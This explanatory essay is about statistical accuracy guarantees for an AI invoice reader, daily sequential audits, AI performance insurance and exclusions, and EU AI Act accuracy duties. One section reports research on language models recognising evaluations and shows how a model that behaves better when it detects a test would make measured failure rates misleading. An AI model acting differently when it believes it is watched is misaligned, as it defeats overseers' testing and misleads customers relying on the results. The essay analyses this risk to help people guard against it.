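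One sign of manipulation is that errors favour one side. Accidental misreadings should be too high about as often as too low, so there is only about a 1% chance that nine or more of the last ten errors on a company's invoices would favour that company by accident. The supplier can limit how many times anyone may resubmit a page, and keep the model's confidence scores from the people who send invoices. The list of approved accounts and the cap on payments still protect against manipulated pages.

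### Models that recognise a test

So far the model has been the same in tests and in use, and only its surroundings have changed. A capable language model may also behave differently in a test because it has worked out that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline and 0.5 for guessing. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents than on chats.

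That model is more than a year old, and later ones may be better at this. The study measured only recognition, and a model can recognise a test without acting differently. But if its behaviour does depend on recognition, a promise based on test results can be badly wrong. For example, a model might fail 0.1% of the time when it recognises a test and 3% of the time otherwise. If it recognises nine out of ten test cases as tests, the measured failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 3% = 0.39%, while the rate in use is 3%. Testing ten times as many cases would only measure the 0.39% more precisely. The statistical bound is still correct for the class of test inputs, but the promise covers a different class.

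An invoice reader probably has nothing in its training that would make it behave differently when it recognises a test. The problem is much more relevant to chatbots and agents, whose test scenarios often look contrived. Making the tests more realistic helps a little. It is better to choose which cases to check after the model has handled them as real work, because then there is no test for it to recognise.

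### An audit that someone can check every day

Each day a program picks pages at random from everything the reader has processed, and clerks read them without seeing the reader's answers. This audit also catches changes nobody thought to look for. Complaints are a poor substitute because customers notice only some of the errors and have little reason to report those in their favour.

Auditing a good model takes a lot of work because it rarely fails. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the failure rate has doubled, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, the supplier needs to check enough pages to expect about nine failures at the old rate. It raises the alarm if it finds 15 or more failures.

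| Old rate | New rate | Pages to audit | Clerks' time at two minutes a page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (scans only) | 4% | about 450 | 15 hours |
| 1% | 2% | about 900 | 30 hours |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | about 3,050 | 100 hours |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | about 91,000 | 3,000 hours |

A supplier that audits 500 pages a month would take six months to collect 3,050, and by then the promise would have expired. It can act sooner if it audits scans separately, because most of the failures are in scans.

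Nobody wants to wait for the whole sample before looking at the results. But a supplier that runs a fresh test every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm has a 74% chance of at least one false alarm in 26 weeks. A sequential test avoids this. The supplier starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each audited page. To test for a rise from 0.3% to 0.6%, it

- multiplies the score by 0.006/0.003 = 2 if the reader failed;
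- multiplies it by 0.994/0.997, about 0.997, if the reader was right;
- raises the alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

If the failure rate is still 0.3%, the average multiplier is 0.003 × 2 + 0.997 × (0.994/0.997) = 1. The score is then like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only fair games. Such a gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the supplier checks after every page, and it is lower if the failure rate is below 0.3%.

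Five failures in the first 150 pages would raise the alarm. If the failure rate has doubled from the start, the alarm comes after about 2,800 pages on average, and if it has jumped to 3%, after about 190. The test is slower when the change comes late, because a long run of correct pages will have pushed the score far below 1. The supplier can restart the score at 1 each month, but each restart has its own 5% chance of a false alarm. The guarantee assumes that audited pages fail independently, so a batch of invoices from one company with an awkward template can set off the alarm too easily.

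A rise in the failure rate from 0.3% to 0.6% doesn't break the 99% promise, so this alarm should start an investigation, not a withdrawal. For withdrawal, the supplier can keep a second score that tests 1% against 2%, which takes about 830 pages on average to raise an alarm if the rate is 2%. The supplier should write down both rules before release, so that it can't change them to excuse a bad result. For example, it could investigate when the 0.3% score reaches 20, send all scans to clerks when they exceed 17% of a customer's pages, and withdraw the promise when the 1% score reaches 20 or someone detects an unannounced change to the model. An audit that triggers no alarm doesn't renew the promise. If the supplier has audited 500 pages and found two failures, neither alarm will sound, but the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.25%, so those pages alone couldn't support a 99% promise.

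### Insurance for a promise

If the promise fails, the customer's remedy depends on the contract. Some suppliers offer a warranty. ITPro's *What is AI insurance?* describes warranties that refund licence fees or cover related costs if a model misses a benchmark, such as a stated accuracy. The supplier can insure itself against these payouts.

Munich Re says it insured its first AI risk in 2018 and its first large language model in 2019. It sells this cover as aiSure. In an example from *Insuring Generative AI*, a company guarantees that its model will catch at least 99% of fraudulent transactions. If the model falls short, the insurer pays for the customer's losses. Businesses can also insure models they built themselves. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the cover requires no legal liability, so a customer does not have to prove in court that anyone was at fault.

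Before it sells a policy, the insurer examines how the company built and monitors its model, then uses past results to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. More robust models get lower premiums. For generative models, Munich Re wants a test tied to one specified task, a clearly defined range of inputs, a clear definition of a wrong answer, and a test sample that represents those inputs. The invoice promise has almost the same requirements, which suggests that a supplier who can't write its promise down will also have trouble insuring it.

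Some policies cover changes that undermine a statistical promise. Munich Re's *aiSure* page describes cover for a model that helps credit unions decide on loans. It includes losses from data drift and shifts in borrowers' behaviour. But for products built on someone else's model, *Insuring Generative AI* says the insurer may pause the guarantee, adjust the promised threshold or change the fee when that model gets worse. Customers have reason to check for such a clause, because it could suspend the guarantee when they are most likely to need it.

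The contract also has to specify whether a high error rate in an audit is enough to trigger a payment, or whether the customer must show that the model's true error rate is too high. The Royal Gazette, a Bermuda newspaper, reports that the insurer Mosaic offers up to €15 million through aiSure and pays when a model misses an accuracy target agreed in advance, which differs for each customer. Suppose the target is 99% and an audit of 1,000 invoices finds 12 errors, a rate of 1.2%. A model with a true error rate of 1% would meet the target, yet it would make 12 or more errors in about 30% of such audits.

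The policy also has to specify which errors count. The Casualty Actuarial Society's slides describe insuring "the risk of errors above expectation". Suppose a company uses a model to read 100,000 invoices a year, with a promised failure rate of 1% and an average loss of £20 per error. If the model fails on 1.5% of the invoices, the losses come to £30,000. A policy of this kind would pay £10,000 for the 500 errors above the promised rate, and the customer would bear the other £20,000. A bank that uses a model to value property could get a different kind of policy, under which Munich Re pays for mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. If a person still reviews the model's output, aiSure may not apply. Munich Re's South African partner told IT-Online that such cases fall under professional indemnity insurance instead.

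### What insurers exclude

Most businesses that suffer a loss from AI have no policy like this and will turn to their ordinary insurance. Many of those policies were written before insurers thought about AI and neither include nor exclude it, which the industry calls silent cover. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an estimate that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is silent. The estimate comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which works on dedicated AI insurance and so has a commercial interest.

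Insurers are now removing some of that cover. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined AI incidents, American lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings. It found a fragmented market in which insurers variously exclude AI risks, amend policies, cover AI explicitly or don't mention it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), written for the think tank CSIS, cites a report by The Information that regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude damage from AI. That figure is a share of requests, so it doesn't show how many businesses have lost cover.

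The Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for American insurers, has written three standard exclusions for generative AI. According to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*, they remove coverage for bodily injury, property damage, or personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI from general liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports growing interest in them. A misread invoice usually causes a purely financial loss, so these exclusions would matter less to the reader's customers than to someone injured by a chatbot's advice. The National Law Review expects similar wording to spread to professional liability policies, which would matter more for invoices.

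*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers treat the threats very differently. For instance, public materials often associate Munich Re with model performance and drift, and other insurers with false statements or deepfakes. The comparison is based on insurers' public statements, not their contracts, so an insurer might still not pay for a listed risk.

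They think the clearest new obstacle is that many customers depend on a few underlying models. Insurance works best when losses are independent. If 1,000 businesses use invoice readers built on the same rented model, one unannounced update could raise the failure rate for all of them in the same week, and the insurer would face 1,000 claims at once. RAND also identifies five ways in which AI losses could accumulate across types of insurance. The risk of such combined losses may be one reason the limits are low. A Munich Re spokesman put the company's maximum for model errors at $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, while insurers that specialise in AI put the potential liabilities of the largest AI companies in the tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

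### Accuracy as a legal duty

The law will require some suppliers to state their model's accuracy. Under Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, the instructions for a high-risk system must declare its accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must also perform consistently throughout its life. Article 13 adds that the instructions must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the accuracy a user can expect.

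The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the EU AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. An invoice reader like Reader 3.2 is probably not high-risk, and its promise ends in June 2027, before either date.

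Neither article sets a minimum accuracy for every system or requires a confidence bound. A supplier could test a model on 100 cases, find three errors and declare 97% accuracy, although the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate would be 7.6%. A regulator might object that this is not good enough for the purpose, but a buyer can't count on that and should ask how many cases the supplier tested, how it chose them and which version of the model it tested. A fine for a false declaration would go to the authorities, so a customer with losses would still need a contract, a court or an insurer to recover them.

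### Why compensation is weak evidence

A warranty or insurance policy decides who pays for a failure, but its existence alone is weak evidence that failures are rare. Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of a company that guarantees its model will catch all fraudulent transactions and pays out for any it misses. No test could show that the model will catch every one, but an insurer can still back the guarantee because it only needs premiums to cover the expected losses, and it can charge more for a worse model.

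A warranty is stronger evidence that a model is reliable when it pays out more per error. Suppose a supplier charges 10p a page to read documents with a model and refunds the fee for every page the model gets wrong. Even at a failure rate of 3%, refunds cost only 0.3p a page, so a supplier with a poor model can easily afford them. If the supplier must instead cover the customer's whole loss, averaging £20 per error, a 3% failure rate costs it 60p a page, six times the fee. At 10p a page, only a supplier with a failure rate below 0.5% could cover those payments, so one that offers full compensation from its own funds probably has good reason to trust its model.

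Insurance weakens that signal by moving the cost to someone else, but it adds another, because the insurer risks its own money and has usually looked at the test results. A customer would learn more from the premium than from the fact that a policy exists. But the insurer relies on the same kinds of evidence as the supplier, and it estimates money lost. A model that makes many cheap mistakes can cost less to insure than one that makes a single expensive mistake, so a customer who cares how often the reader is wrong still needs the test results and the audit.
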